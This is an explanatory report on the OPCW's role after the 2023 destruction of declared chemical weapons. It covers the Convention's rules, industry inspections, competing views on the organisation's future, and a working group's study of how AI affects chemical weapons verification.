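# The OPCW after the destruction of declared chemical weapons stockpiles

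## What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires and what was completed in 2023

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy, under international inspection, any they hold. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and binds 193 states, known as States Parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body in The Hague, carries out the Convention. In July 2023, the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last chemical weapons that States Parties had declared. Its priority since then has been to prevent re-emergence, the return of chemical weapons through a state programme, a group or an individual.

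### The ban and the organisation behind it

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention commits each State Party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also bars states from making military preparations to use them or helping anyone else break the ban. States must destroy the weapons and production plants they own, along with any weapons they left on another state's territory. Police may use tear gas and similar riot control agents, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of poison gas in war. The Convention extended the prohibition to possession and set up a permanent organisation to check compliance.

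Every State Party has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's highest organ, which meets yearly and reviews how the whole treaty is working about every five years. The Conference tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Between sessions, the work is supervised by the Executive Council, whose 41 member states the Conference elects from regional groups for two-year terms. Some seats usually go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. Concerns about a state's compliance normally come to the Council before they reach the Conference. No state has a veto in either organ, but a Council decision of substance needs two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

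The Technical Secretariat is the OPCW's permanent staff, including its inspectors. A Director-General leads it for a four-year term that can be renewed once, and neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from a government. Fernando Arias, a Spanish diplomat, held the post until 2026, when Sabrina Dallafior succeeded him. The Secretariat must tell the Council about any doubt over compliance that arises in its verification work and that it cannot resolve with the state concerned. The member states then decide what to do.

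The Convention also provides for a Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Director-General on science and technology. Clapham and Hotchkiss, who work on science policy at the OPCW, write in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (2025) that no other disarmament treaty mandates such a board. Its 25 members come from universities, industry and government, but serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. They can recommend temporary working groups on particular subjects, and they write a long report before each five-yearly review.

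### What counts as a chemical weapon

Article II of the Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list. It starts from toxic chemicals, meaning any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Many ordinary products meet that description. These chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only while their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion.

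The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Chlorine shows how the criterion works. A waterworks can lawfully keep chlorine to kill bacteria in drinking water, because the purpose is peaceful and the stock matches the volume of water the plant treats. If someone diverts a cylinder of it to gas a village, the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon as soon as that person holds it for that purpose, before anyone has breathed it. A device specifically designed to release it is a chemical weapon too. Quantity also matters, so a waterworks with many times more chlorine than it could ever use would need to explain the excess, whatever purpose it gave. Chlorine appears in no list of warfare agents,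 but the criterion applies to it anyway. The German army used it at Ypres in 1915, and the OPCW's *Preventing the Re-Emergence of Chemical Weapons* gives it as an example of an unlisted chemical in very wide industrial use that attackers have also used recently as a weapon.

In February 2026, five European governments told the OPCW that their investigations had found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first identified in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on any of the Convention's lists, but the Convention bans using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity. According to the summary in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General replied that it made no difference whether the poison was listed or whether it came from a frog or a laboratory.

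The criterion therefore covers chemicals that nobody has yet made, and states need not amend the treaty each time a chemist finds a new poison. But it is much harder to inspect against than a list of specific chemicals, because an inspector can sample a tank to identify its contents but cannot tell from the sample what the owner intends to do with them. The drafters therefore also wrote lists of chemicals for routine verification.

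### From declaration to inspection

The lists annexed to the Convention, called the three Schedules, sort known agents and precursors by how dangerous they are as weapons or weapon ingredients and how much legitimate industry uses them. The Convention adds a fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", for plants that work with chemicals on no Schedule but may be capable of making weapons-related materials. These are broadly plants that synthesise organic chemicals in quantity. The criteria below come from the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, and the inspection counts come from the Director-General's statement of March 2026.

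| Category | Criteria | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Developed or used primarily as a weapon; little or no peaceful use | VX, a nerve agent | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Usable for weapons production; certain legitimate uses; no large-scale commercial production | Thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor also used in inks | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Usable for weapons production; significant legitimate uses; large-scale commercial production | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | 10 |
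| Other chemical production facilities | Chemicals on no Schedule; plant may be capable of weapons-related production | A plant making organic chemicals for industry | 130 |

A plant that makes only chlorine falls outside all four rows because chlorine is neither a scheduled chemical nor an organic one. Routine verification therefore does not cover chlorine production, although the Convention bans using chlorine as a weapon.

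Each State Party has to pass laws that make the Convention's prohibitions binding on people and companies, and to name a National Authority as its point of contact with the OPCW. In the United Kingdom, the National Authority is an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes the office's work on declarations, inspections and licences. *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* (Arias, 2025) reports that a third of the members had yet to adopt comprehensive legislation. Without such laws, a government has little power to make a company report anything.

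The state uses the information it collects to submit a declaration to the Secretariat within 30 days of joining and every year after that. The annual declarations cover both past and expected activities. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), those for 2026 include projected activities and anticipated production at Schedule 1 facilities and anticipated activities at Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites. States also report their imports and exports of scheduled chemicals. They may not trade in Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with countries outside the Convention, and they may sell such countries Schedule 3 chemicals only with an end-use certificate and a promise not to pass them on.

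Inspectors then make routine visits to a selection of the declared sites to check whether the declarations are accurate and complete. The OPCW calls these visits "cooperative events" and says the teams do not take an investigative approach. The treaty also requires the organisation to use the least intrusive methods that will achieve its purpose and to avoid undue intrusion into lawful chemistry. By the end of August 2025, the Secretariat had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It made 200 such visits in 39 countries in 2025, almost two-thirds of them to sites in the fourth category, which need not have any scheduled chemicals present.

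Any State Party that doubts another's compliance can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, at a declared or undeclared site. The inspected state cannot refuse, and it may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in that decision. The team looks for facts about the possible violation, but the inspected state may shield sensitive equipment and data unrelated to the Convention.

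This power is formidable on paper, but only a state can invoke it, and none had done so as of October 2025. The Secretariat runs exercises to stay in practice. It also has procedures for investigating allegations that someone used a chemical weapon. These establish whether the weapon was used. Attribution, which means identifying who used it, is a separate and far more contested task.

### What ended in July 2023

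On 7 July 2023 workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the declared stockpile of the United States, the last state to finish. The OPCW (2023) announced the same day that 72,304.34 metric tonnes had been destroyed across all countries since 1997. Eight states had declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that asked the OPCW not to name it, widely understood to be South Korea. The United States and Russia held by far the most. Syria, which joined only in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes.

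The Convention allowed ten years to destroy the declared stockpiles, but the work took 26, with missed deadlines along the way. This was partly because destroying the agents safely proved harder and more expensive than making them, as Arias (2024) observed in *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW*. Fourteen states had also declared 97 production facilities, and by August 2025 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

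In 2023, the OPCW finished verifying the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles its members had declared. This was a large achievement, but the OPCW had not verified, or claimed to have verified, that the world was free of chemical weapons.

### What did not end

The largest remaining destruction task is in China, where the Japanese army abandoned chemical munitions at the end of the Second World War. Many were left in pits, where they have corroded for eighty years with most of their explosive and agent still active. By 31 January 2026 Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, about 86 per cent. China complains of missed deadlines, and its delegation did so again at the November 2026 Conference, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). The Director-General said in a March statement that nobody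 should say the OPCW's period of destruction is over until Japan has cleared the last of these weapons.

The Convention treats "old" chemical weapons separately. These were made before 1925, or between 1925 and 1946 if they are now too deteriorated to use. They are still being found, and in the winter of 2025–26 inspectors visited some in Belgium, France, Germany and the United States. Others will never be counted, because the Convention lets each state decide whether to declare and destroy weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 and has left buried, or that were dumped at sea before 1985.

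The Convention requires that a weapons factory converted to civilian use be no easier to turn to weapons production than any comparable civilian plant. Inspectors return to check this, and in the same winter they visited one converted plant in Russia and one in Iraq.

Undeclared weapons are the most troubling item because an inspection system that begins with declarations has no routine way of finding them. In August 2026, for example, ten years after the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the former government had never reported, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The bombs were discovered only after that government fell.

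As of September 2025, four states also remained outside the Convention. Israel has signed it but not ratified it, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed. The list has not changed since Palestine joined in 2018. These states are not required to submit declarations to the OPCW, and they do not accept routine inspections. North Korea is the most serious case because many governments believe it holds a large stockpile.

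After a quarter of a century overseeing destruction, the OPCW still has some of that work left, chiefly the shells in China, but it will eventually end. The industry inspections have no end date. Arias recalls that when governments negotiated the Convention, some of those involved expected the OPCW to close once the stockpiles were gone, or to shrink to a very small Secretariat. He thinks events have proved them wrong, though a Director-General would be unlikely to argue for closure. The treaty gives little guidance. It allows the Conference to review the make-up of the Executive Council once destruction is complete, but it doesn't set out what the staff and inspectors should do then. In 2011, when much of the destruction still lay ahead, an advisory panel took up the question of what the OPCW should be for once the declared weapons were gone, and member states have argued about it since.

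## The main views of what the OPCW should become

### A smaller organisation

When the Turkish diplomat Ahmet Üzümcü became Director-General in July 2010, some member states were arguing that the Secretariat could shrink once the declared stockpiles were destroyed, since a limited staff could handle routine work such as industry inspections and training. Üzümcü recalled this in a 2023 speech posted online by the European Chemical Society (EuChemS), but did not name the states.

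The workload figures supported the case for a smaller OPCW. Inspectors had to be permanently present at the destruction plants. Ralf Trapp, an independent consultant on chemical and biological disarmament, estimated that stockpiles and former weapons factories took up about three-quarters of the OPCW's verification resources. Writing in *Agent of change?* (Vignard, Kelle and colleagues, 2012), an issue of a United Nations disarmament journal, he expected the number of inspectors to fall well below 100. A state with no stockpile and little chemical industry, paying its dues during a financial crisis, had some reason to ask why it should pay for more.

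Some of the OPCW's duties arise without warning. A State Party may demand a challenge inspection, someone may use a chemical weapon, or a new member may have a stockpile. Visits to ordinary factories do little to prepare inspectors for these. Richard Guthrie, in a chapter of *The future of the CWC in the post-destruction phase* (Zanders, Balci and colleagues, 2013), described the danger of "failure from success", in which the Convention reduces the threat, governments cut its resources because the threat looks small, and the weakened organisation then fails to notice when the weapons return.

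Later that year, Üzümcü asked for volunteers for an OPCW mission to Syria, which was in the middle of a civil war. Sixty inspectors were ready, more than he needed, because the Secretariat had begun training them to work in a conflict zone after the war broke out in 2011. By his account, talk of downsizing had stopped by the time of the mission, and the mission strengthened governments' will to keep the organisation capable.

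### Prevention of re-emergence as the chief task

Üzümcü had answered the downsizing proposal by commissioning a report on the OPCW's future. He appointed 14 independent experts, who first met in The Hague in December 2010 (OPCW 2010). The chairman was Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat who had led the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq, and Trapp was a member. They delivered their report on 15 July 2011. According to the OPCW's *Advisory Panel Submits Report to Director-General* (2011), Ekéus hoped it would serve as "something of a reform-agenda".

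The panel recommended that the OPCW move from eliminating stockpiles to ensuring that chemical warfare never returns, while helping peaceful chemistry flourish. It wanted the organisation to remain the world's repository of expertise on chemical weapons, and it warned of "institutional fossilisation" if the OPCW did not adapt. The members thought the Convention was flexible enough for states to change the OPCW's policies and working methods without renegotiating the treaty.

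Some diplomats described the change as a move from disarmament to non-proliferation. Trapp objected that disarmament would remain the core of the OPCW's work, and that the organisation was moving from creating a world without chemical weapons to preserving one. Guthrie also avoided "non-proliferation", because the word suggests weapons spreading from those who have them to those who do not, and recalls the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to keep their weapons for the time being. The Convention makes no such distinction between states, so he preferred to speak of preventing re-emergence.

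The Secretariat's official vision, set out in the *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025), is now a world free of chemical weapons, "with a focus on preventing their re-emergence". It plans to work towards this through inspections, national laws, protection against attacks, training, outreach to chemists and industry, and close monitoring of new technology. It also offers to help States Parties comprehensively review industry inspections. A new Office of Special Missions coordinates challenge inspections and investigations, and the Secretariat intends to rehire former staff for such missions, which suggests that their expertise is hard to replace.

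The Secretariat wants every State Party to have a National Authority, and 75 per cent of them to have laws covering all the initial measures under the Convention. In July 2011, 88 of 188 members had legislation covering all the key areas, according to figures that the political scientist Alexander Kelle compiled for the volume by Vignard and colleagues. If about two-thirds have it now, as Arias's 2025 figure implies, roughly 16 more countries would have to pass such laws by 2028 to meet the target.

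But the number of laws passed does not show how much danger they have removed. Prevention is harder to measure than the destruction of stockpiles, because nobody can count the weapons that a visit or a training course stopped someone from making. Guthrie saw that this would make prevention hard to defend in budget negotiations, where governments ask what their spending has achieved. Jean Pascal Zanders, the Belgian disarmament researcher who edited the 2013 volume, thought the panel's proposals were mostly incremental, possibly because its members had to reach consensus. He called the report an excellent point of departure but not a strategy. His criticism also applies to the current plan. Governments that want tougher inspections and governments that want more training can both endorse "preventing re-emergence", and the plan sets no priority between them for when money is short.

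### Trapp: inspections sized to past threats

Trapp's contribution to the 2013 volume starts from the question of how much poison an inspection system needs to be able to find. The answer has changed since negotiators first discussed the question.

| Period | Main threat | Amount that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | War between East and West | Several thousand tonnes of agent |
| 1980s | New state programmes, as in the Iran–Iraq War | 50 to several hundred tonnes |
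| After September 2001 | Terrorists and other small users | Several tonnes of industrial chemicals, kilograms of traditional agents and some new ones, grams of toxins |

The negotiators wrote the Convention's industry rules with the 1980s figures in mind. For most activities in the chemical industry, the duty to declare or to accept inspections begins at between 30 and 200 tonnes. Thirty tonnes is 3,000 times a 10-kilogram batch of nerve agent and three million times 10 grams of a toxin. Two hundred tonnes is 20,000 times the same batch of nerve agent.

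These ratios need some care, because a threshold measures how much of a chemical a plant handles in a year, not the smallest amount of poison an inspector could notice, and the rules for Schedule 1 agents are much tighter. Even so, a small programme could escape detection. A hidden workshop making 10 kilograms never enters the declaration system. If a declared plant with an output of 30 tonnes made the same 10 kilograms on the side, that would be 0.03 per cent of its production, which ordinary losses and measuring errors could easily hide.

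Attackers have used small amounts. In *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* (2019), Zanders recounts that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo planned to make 80 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin but made only kilograms. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13 people. The assassins who used nerve agents in Malaysia in 2017 and Britain in 2018 needed only a few grams.

Trapp also doubted that inspectors would recognise an unfamiliar weapon during an inspection. When he wrote in 2013, States Parties had limited the inspectors' official database for chemical analysis to scheduled chemicals. A team could consult a commercial database only if the inspected state agreed. It could send samples to an outside laboratory, but no team had yet done so in a real industry inspection. Plants in the fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", did not have to name the chemicals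 that triggered their declarations, and nobody tracked where those chemicals went. The inspectors who had seen weapons factories were leaving because the OPCW limits how long its staff may serve.

He proposed that inspectors, besides checking declarations and looking for undeclared scheduled chemicals, judge whether the activity at a site was consistent with the Convention. This would bring inspections much closer to the general purpose criterion, which is based on the owner's intentions.

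At a plant that makes organic phosphorus compounds for flame retardants, a team checking figures would compare the plant's records with its declaration and perhaps test for nerve agents and their precursors. A team following Trapp's method might also ask why a maker of fairly harmless compounds needs equipment for handling highly toxic ones, whether the output matches the orders, and whether published information about the company fits what its managers say. Each oddity might have an innocent explanation, such as a plan to make pesticides next year. The inspectors would have to weigh the answers together, which takes more skill than checking figures.

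Trapp also wanted the choice of sites to be more selective. Kelle reports that by 2012 states had declared almost 4,300 inspectable plants in the fourth category, and the OPCW had made about 1,000 inspections of them. At the rate states had agreed for 2014, 157 inspections a year, reaching the rest would take at least 20 years. The OPCW fell short of that rate in 2025. The Convention lets the Secretariat use other available information as well as states' declarations when it selects sites, and it lets states propose plants for inspection. Trapp found that the Secretariat used only declared data and that states had never proposed any plants.

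His remedy would make inspections more intrusive. Questions about customers, processes and equipment touch on commercial secrets, and the system depends on companies and governments being willing to cooperate. In *The OPCW in Transition*, a paper from around the time of the 2013 review conference, Trapp accepted that inspections should be no more intrusive than necessary. He expected resistance, though perhaps less than some states had shown to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives nuclear inspectors wider access to sites and information.

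At the 2008 review conference, China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, argued that the Convention contains a fixed "hierarchy of risks" and that the number of inspections should therefore follow the order of the Schedules, with the fourth category last. The United States wanted more inspections in the fourth category and better selection of plants. Switzerland proposed a formula that ranked sites by risk and gave the highest rank to flexible plants making more than 200 tonnes a year of chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. China had declared more than 1,400 plants in the fourth category and India more than 500, so both had a practical interest in the outcome.

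Trapp's remedy would also have limits even if everyone accepted it. Better judgement at declared plants would not reveal an undeclared workshop. Lowering the thresholds would extend inspections to more sites, including laboratories and small producers of biological molecules. He expected those firms to object on grounds of secrecy and cost, as they had when governments tried to create inspections for the biological weapons treaty. For very small quantities, he relied more on national laws and local emergency services. A chemical attack leaves only hours to respond, so help from The Hague would usually arrive too late.

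### Zanders: a treaty fails when nobody responds

Zanders shares much of this criticism of inspections, but he worries more about what governments do when somebody breaks the ban. In his chapter of the 2013 volume, he observes that diplomats called the Convention a success without having defined success or failure. They counted tonnes destroyed, members gained and inspections conducted. Once destruction is complete and almost every country has joined, most of those numbers barely change, and they are a poor measure of how well the treaty is working.

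Zanders then considers several events that he regards as serious, but not as failures of the Convention. A state could start a new weapons programme, develop an unlisted poison without reporting it, use chemical weapons or leave the treaty. Terrorists could kill people with an incapacitating chemical. The Convention's drafters expected violations and wrote procedures for dealing with them, so in his view it fails when the other States Parties do not respond.

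The missed destruction deadline of April 2012 gives his distinction some support. The negotiators had regarded a missed deadline as one of the worst possible breaches. Yet when Libya, Russia and the United States reported their delays to the Conference that November, no state protested. The other members had already agreed to extensions with strict monitoring and reporting, and they were confident that none of the three was trying to keep its weapons. Their response was good enough for the treaty to survive the breach.

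That was an easy case, because all three states admitted the delay and let inspectors watch the work. A government that denies having used poison is a much harder case. Zanders does not say how strong a response must be to count as adequate. Under his definition, the Convention can hardly ever fail if a critical statement is enough, but it is quite likely to fail if the response must stop the violations. By 2019 he was asking when a poisoning is a domestic crime and when it is an international incident, and in which cases governments might prefer to keep the OPCW out.

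He also describes a slower danger, which he calls "failure by routine". Inspectors follow the same procedures year after year, come to expect the same results, and treat anything unusual as a harmless exception. The rules make this worse by restricting which equipment a team may bring and how far it may pursue an anomaly. As the lists of chemicals age, inspections deal with a threat that matters less and less. Governments see that they get little security for their money and cut the budget, which leaves inspectors even less able to find anything new.

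Zanders argues that States Parties must choose between running the OPCW as an ordinary bureaucracy and running it as a security institution. A bureaucracy matches its staff to its expected workload, while a security institution, like a fire brigade, keeps people and equipment that it may not need for years. The OPCW's management system rewards measurable results, so the OPCW could score well every year and still lack the inspectors for an emergency. Zanders cites the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, in which an earthquake and tsunami of a size expected once in several centuries struck a plant about four decades after it opened. His argument is a direct reply to the states that wanted a smaller Secretariat, but he does not say how much spare capacity is enough.

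Part of Zanders's answer is foresight, by which he means imagining and preparing for several possible futures rather than trying to predict one. His example is the German chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915. Synthetic chemistry, mass production and new military doctrine had developed separately for decades in plain view, but few people foresaw that a stalemate in the trenches would bring them together as a new weapon. Zanders proposed a multidisciplinary body, similar to the Scientific Advisory Board, to look for such combinations. He also suggested that governments rehearse the political decisions that follow an inspection, as they already do for the inspection itself.

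In March 2011, Zanders warned in *The CWC Beyond the 2012 Destruction Deadline* that delays in destroying chemical weapons could postpone reform, and that failing to change would make the OPCW irrelevant. But two years later, he thought the slow transition might prove fortunate because it gave states a chance to agree on a direction.

His other answer is to involve chemists. Zanders chaired the OPCW's Advisory Board on Education and Outreach in 2017, as The Trench's *CWC 20th anniversary* shows, and in February 2018 the board produced a report on preventing the re-emergence of chemical weapons. In a speech to States Parties that May, which appears in The Trench's *Promoting chemical knowledge*, he quoted the board's definition of prevention. It covers what the OPCW and governments do to carry out the Convention, and what scientific bodies, universities, civil society groups and individuals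 do to encourage responsible behaviour. Members of the board had helped to write ethical guidelines for chemists and persuaded chemical societies to condemn the use of chlorine as a weapon. Zanders also wanted National Authorities to reach secondary school pupils, before they enter the profession. He has continued to write teaching material, including *Chemical Weapons*, a unit in a European online course. The unit's February 2025 version covers the history of these weapons and current challenges to the ban.

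Education could plausibly help a chemist recognise a suspicious order or refuse a dubious project. It is less likely to stop a government that recruits willing scientists and protects them from prosecution. Zanders's own history suggests this limit, since he says the chemists of 1914 fully understood how their work was changing society.

### Peaceful cooperation or export controls

For many developing countries, the most important part of the Convention is its promise of cooperation in peaceful chemistry. Article XI requires States Parties to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they carry out the treaty. Zanders explains in an undated manuscript on the article that the ability to make chemical weapons has spread well beyond the countries that held them, so the disarmament treaty also has to cover industries in countries that never had such weapons and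 may feel no threat from them. Their governments have to pass laws, file declarations and receive inspectors, and access to chemicals, equipment and training gives them a reason to join and stay involved.

The states that stress export controls start from the promise in Article I not to help anyone else break the ban. A government cannot keep that promise if it does not know what its companies sell abroad. According to Kelle, 108 of the 188 members had fully written the Convention's controls on trade in scheduled chemicals into national law by 2011. Many of the others probably traded little in these chemicals, but smugglers could still route shipments through their territory. Records of imports and exports often did not match, and the OPCW had no central system for following up the differences.

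The sharpest dispute is over the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemicals and equipment useful for weapons. Its members see these controls as a way to meet their obligations under the Convention. Critics see the group as a club outside the treaty that restricts trade with countries in good standing under it. There is a similar dispute over the OPCW's assistance budget. Some developed states want most of it spent on helping countries pass the laws the Convention requires, but some recipients object.

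Flexible chemical equipment can make medicines or weapons, so cooperation without any controls could help the next violator. But strict controls can put off the countries whose laws and customs officers the system needs. In 2012, Kelle proposed balancing the two, using broader cooperation to keep countries with little chemical industry engaged. Trapp agreed that cooperation mattered but did not expect the OPCW to become a development agency. Other organisations already worked on chemical safety, and the OPCW would have to find a role among them.

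In 2013 Zanders thought the old disputes over export controls had almost disappeared, citing a new programme of cooperation that states had adopted. Kelle, who left the OPCW in 2019 and has since worked at the German peace research institute IFSH, later studied how governments argued about the two obligations at successive review conferences. The summary in IFSH's *Working Paper on Norm Contestation in the CW Prohibition Regime* reports persistent divisions that may last for the foreseeable future.

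### Where the views part

These positions differ most on whether inspectors are looking in the right places. The states that wanted a smaller Secretariat thought a modest programme of routine inspections would be enough, and those that defend the hierarchy of risks want inspections to follow the existing categories. Trapp and Zanders think those categories fit past weapons programmes too closely to reveal a new one.

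Trapp and Zanders also disagree about how far governments can be relied on to act. The more searching inspections Trapp proposes would give governments better information, but they would still have to decide what to do with it. An inspector's judgement that a plant makes no commercial sense is easier to dispute than a finding that a declared figure is false. Such inspections would therefore depend even more on political will, which Zanders regards as the real test of the Convention.

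## Whether inspections can keep up with artificial intelligence and new chemistry

The Convention already bans any new poison that someone designs with AI and makes to kill people, because the general purpose criterion depends on the owner's intentions. Routine inspections are less adaptable, since they cover mainly listed chemicals and large plants. The lists also change slowly. Four entries for nerve agents were added to Schedule 1 in 2020. In the OPCW report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of the Scientific Advisory Board says that so little public information exists about these substances that the OPCW finds it harder to choose detectors and protective equipment for them.

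### How AI could weaken the signs of a weapons programme

Making a highly toxic agent has traditionally required precursors, specialised equipment, suppliers, and people with long practical experience who could rescue a failing reaction or scale up one that worked. All of these can leave traces. An intelligence service can watch for odd purchases or for weapons chemists who change employers, and an inspector can ask why a plant owns equipment its business does not need.

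AI design software could allow some early chemical weapons research to be done without leaving physical traces. The software predicts a molecule's properties, including its toxicity, from its structure, so a researcher can compare thousands of candidates before making any of them. Drug companies use these predictions to discard harmful compounds. Someone developing a weapon could use them to find harmful compounds, and inspectors would have nothing to sample from that stage of the work.

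Once a target molecule has been chosen, synthesis planning software works backwards from it to simpler starting materials and proposes the reactions in between. A programme that relied on it might need fewer experienced chemists, so fewer people would know about the work.

Automated laboratories do the physical work as well. At a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the company's robots carry them out. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. Lee and colleagues identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations in a 2025 RAND paper that the OPCW working group cites. The group is concerned that someone could in principle combine AI planning with such a service to obtain a complex molecule without handling chemicals or running equipment.

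The laboratory would then order the materials itself, so a government that tracks purchases would see only part of the activity. The customer might also be in another country. In 2025, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described how this complicates export controls, which have to cover both goods and technology that crosses borders as data.

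Automation may also create new evidence. A well-designed cloud laboratory logs its users and their instructions, which a secret workshop is unlikely to do. But the company holds that log, and the OPCW does not routinely inspect small laboratories that work with unlisted chemicals and produce far less than the tens of tonnes at which most industry duties begin.

### The working group's study

In April 2024 the Director-General brought ten outside experts on AI to The Hague. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI and existential risk, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants. In July he announced a temporary working group on AI, which the Board had recommended, according to the OPCW (2025). That October, Morocco and the OPCW co-hosted a conference in Rabat, which 190 people from 46 States Parties attended. According to the OPCW (2025),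 the conference stressed that developing countries should share in the benefits of AI. In June 2025 the OPCW held a first workshop with China, in Shanghai.

The working group had one year, 2025, to establish how AI affects the Convention and what risks and opportunities it creates. Its mandate covered six technical areas: synthesis planning, automated production, data management, predicting chemical properties, combining data from several sensors, and training. The members had to ask what had become possible in each area and which obstacles were likely to remain. They also considered what might reveal misuse and which tools were mature enough for the OPCW to adopt.

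The group's 15 members came from 14 States Parties. They worked in universities and in the technology and chemical industries, or sat on the Board. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired the group, with Hajar Mousannif as her deputy. They first met in April, then in June at an AI centre in Shanghai that serves the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). The September meeting was at the OPCW's own Centre for Chemistry and Technology, according to the *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

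The working group heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts, and divided the work among four subgroups. The whole group then agreed the findings and recommendations by consensus. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, stresses that the study was purely scientific and technical and left political questions to the Director-General and States Parties. The group relied on presentations and published research, so its warnings about misuse are judgements about what the tools make possible, not a record of actual misuse.

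The group found that AI was already changing areas of chemistry that matter to the Convention. Automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research, but they were becoming easier to buy and run remotely. AI could also help inspectors if the OPCW hired specialists and organized its data. The members also warned of accidental misuse by people who trust a program's output too much or do not know the rules. They thought no single study could remain sufficient for long and made 16 recommendations.

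| Group | No. | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 | Keep AI under review through staff assessments, expert meetings or groups of the Board |
| Monitoring | 2 | Follow automated laboratories and explore real uses in exercises |
| Outreach | 3 | Strengthen ties with United Nations bodies, governments and AI safety initiatives |
| Outreach | 4 | List the suppliers of synthesis planning software, especially those that do not verify users, and alert them to the risks |
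| Outreach | 5 | Form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers |
| Outreach | 6 | Draw up a list of signs of AI misuse for national authorities |
| Verification | 7 | Build an AI system for processing declarations, with human review |
| Verification | 8 | Look for other uses in verification, such as finding anomalies and analysing public information |
| Verification | 9 | Evaluate or develop AI models for detecting and identifying chemicals |
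| Readiness and training | 10 | Hire data scientists and software engineers |
| Readiness and training | 11 | Train inspectors with virtual reality and similar tools |
| Readiness and training | 12 | Simulate chemical plants and incidents for training |
| Readiness and training | 13 | Build a secure chatbot for staff |
| Readiness and training | 14 | Explore AI tools for mapping chemicals related to known agents, and for finding gaps in existing controls |
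| Capacity building | 15 | Train States Parties in AI, data management and the recognition of misuse |
| Capacity building | 16 | Pair states that are advanced in AI with states that are less so |

Only three of the 16 recommendations fall under verification. None would change which plants a state must declare or how far an inspector may probe, the changes Trapp wanted in 2013. Recommendation 14 comes closest, because the OPCW group suggested that research under it could inform future amendments to the Schedules.

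### What AI could find in the declarations

The seventh and most detailed recommendation deals with paperwork. About 90 States Parties submit declarations, which may be in any of six languages and run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Staff must enter such data by hand, which is slow and introduces errors, and many older records exist only on paper. These problems make it hard to compare a state's figures over time or with those of its trading partners.

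The group modelled its solution on software that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has begun to develop. The process would have five steps:

1. The software converts each declaration, old or new, into machine-readable text. The original stays exactly as the state submitted it, mistakes included.
2. The software translates the text into English, and someone with professional command of both languages checks the result. This is difficult work because one compound can have several names.
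3. The software extracts the relevant data and puts them into a standard form. An expert corrects any errors in the extraction and approves the record only when it matches the original.
4. The approved record goes into a secure database that staff can search by meaning, so that a search for one term also finds declarations that used another.
5. Staff use the database to look for discrepancies and trends, and decide what they mean. A log shows who checked, approved and opened each record.

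The system would run on computers cut off from outside networks. The group advised starting with a small pilot and setting in advance an error rate that would trigger a review.

If one state declared that it had exported 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to another, and the second declared that it had imported 25, the system could flag the 15-tonne difference once staff had approved both records. The difference might come from a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, a clerical error, or diversion to a weapons programme. OPCW staff would still have to ask the two governments which it was. The system could also show that a plant's output had doubled in a year.

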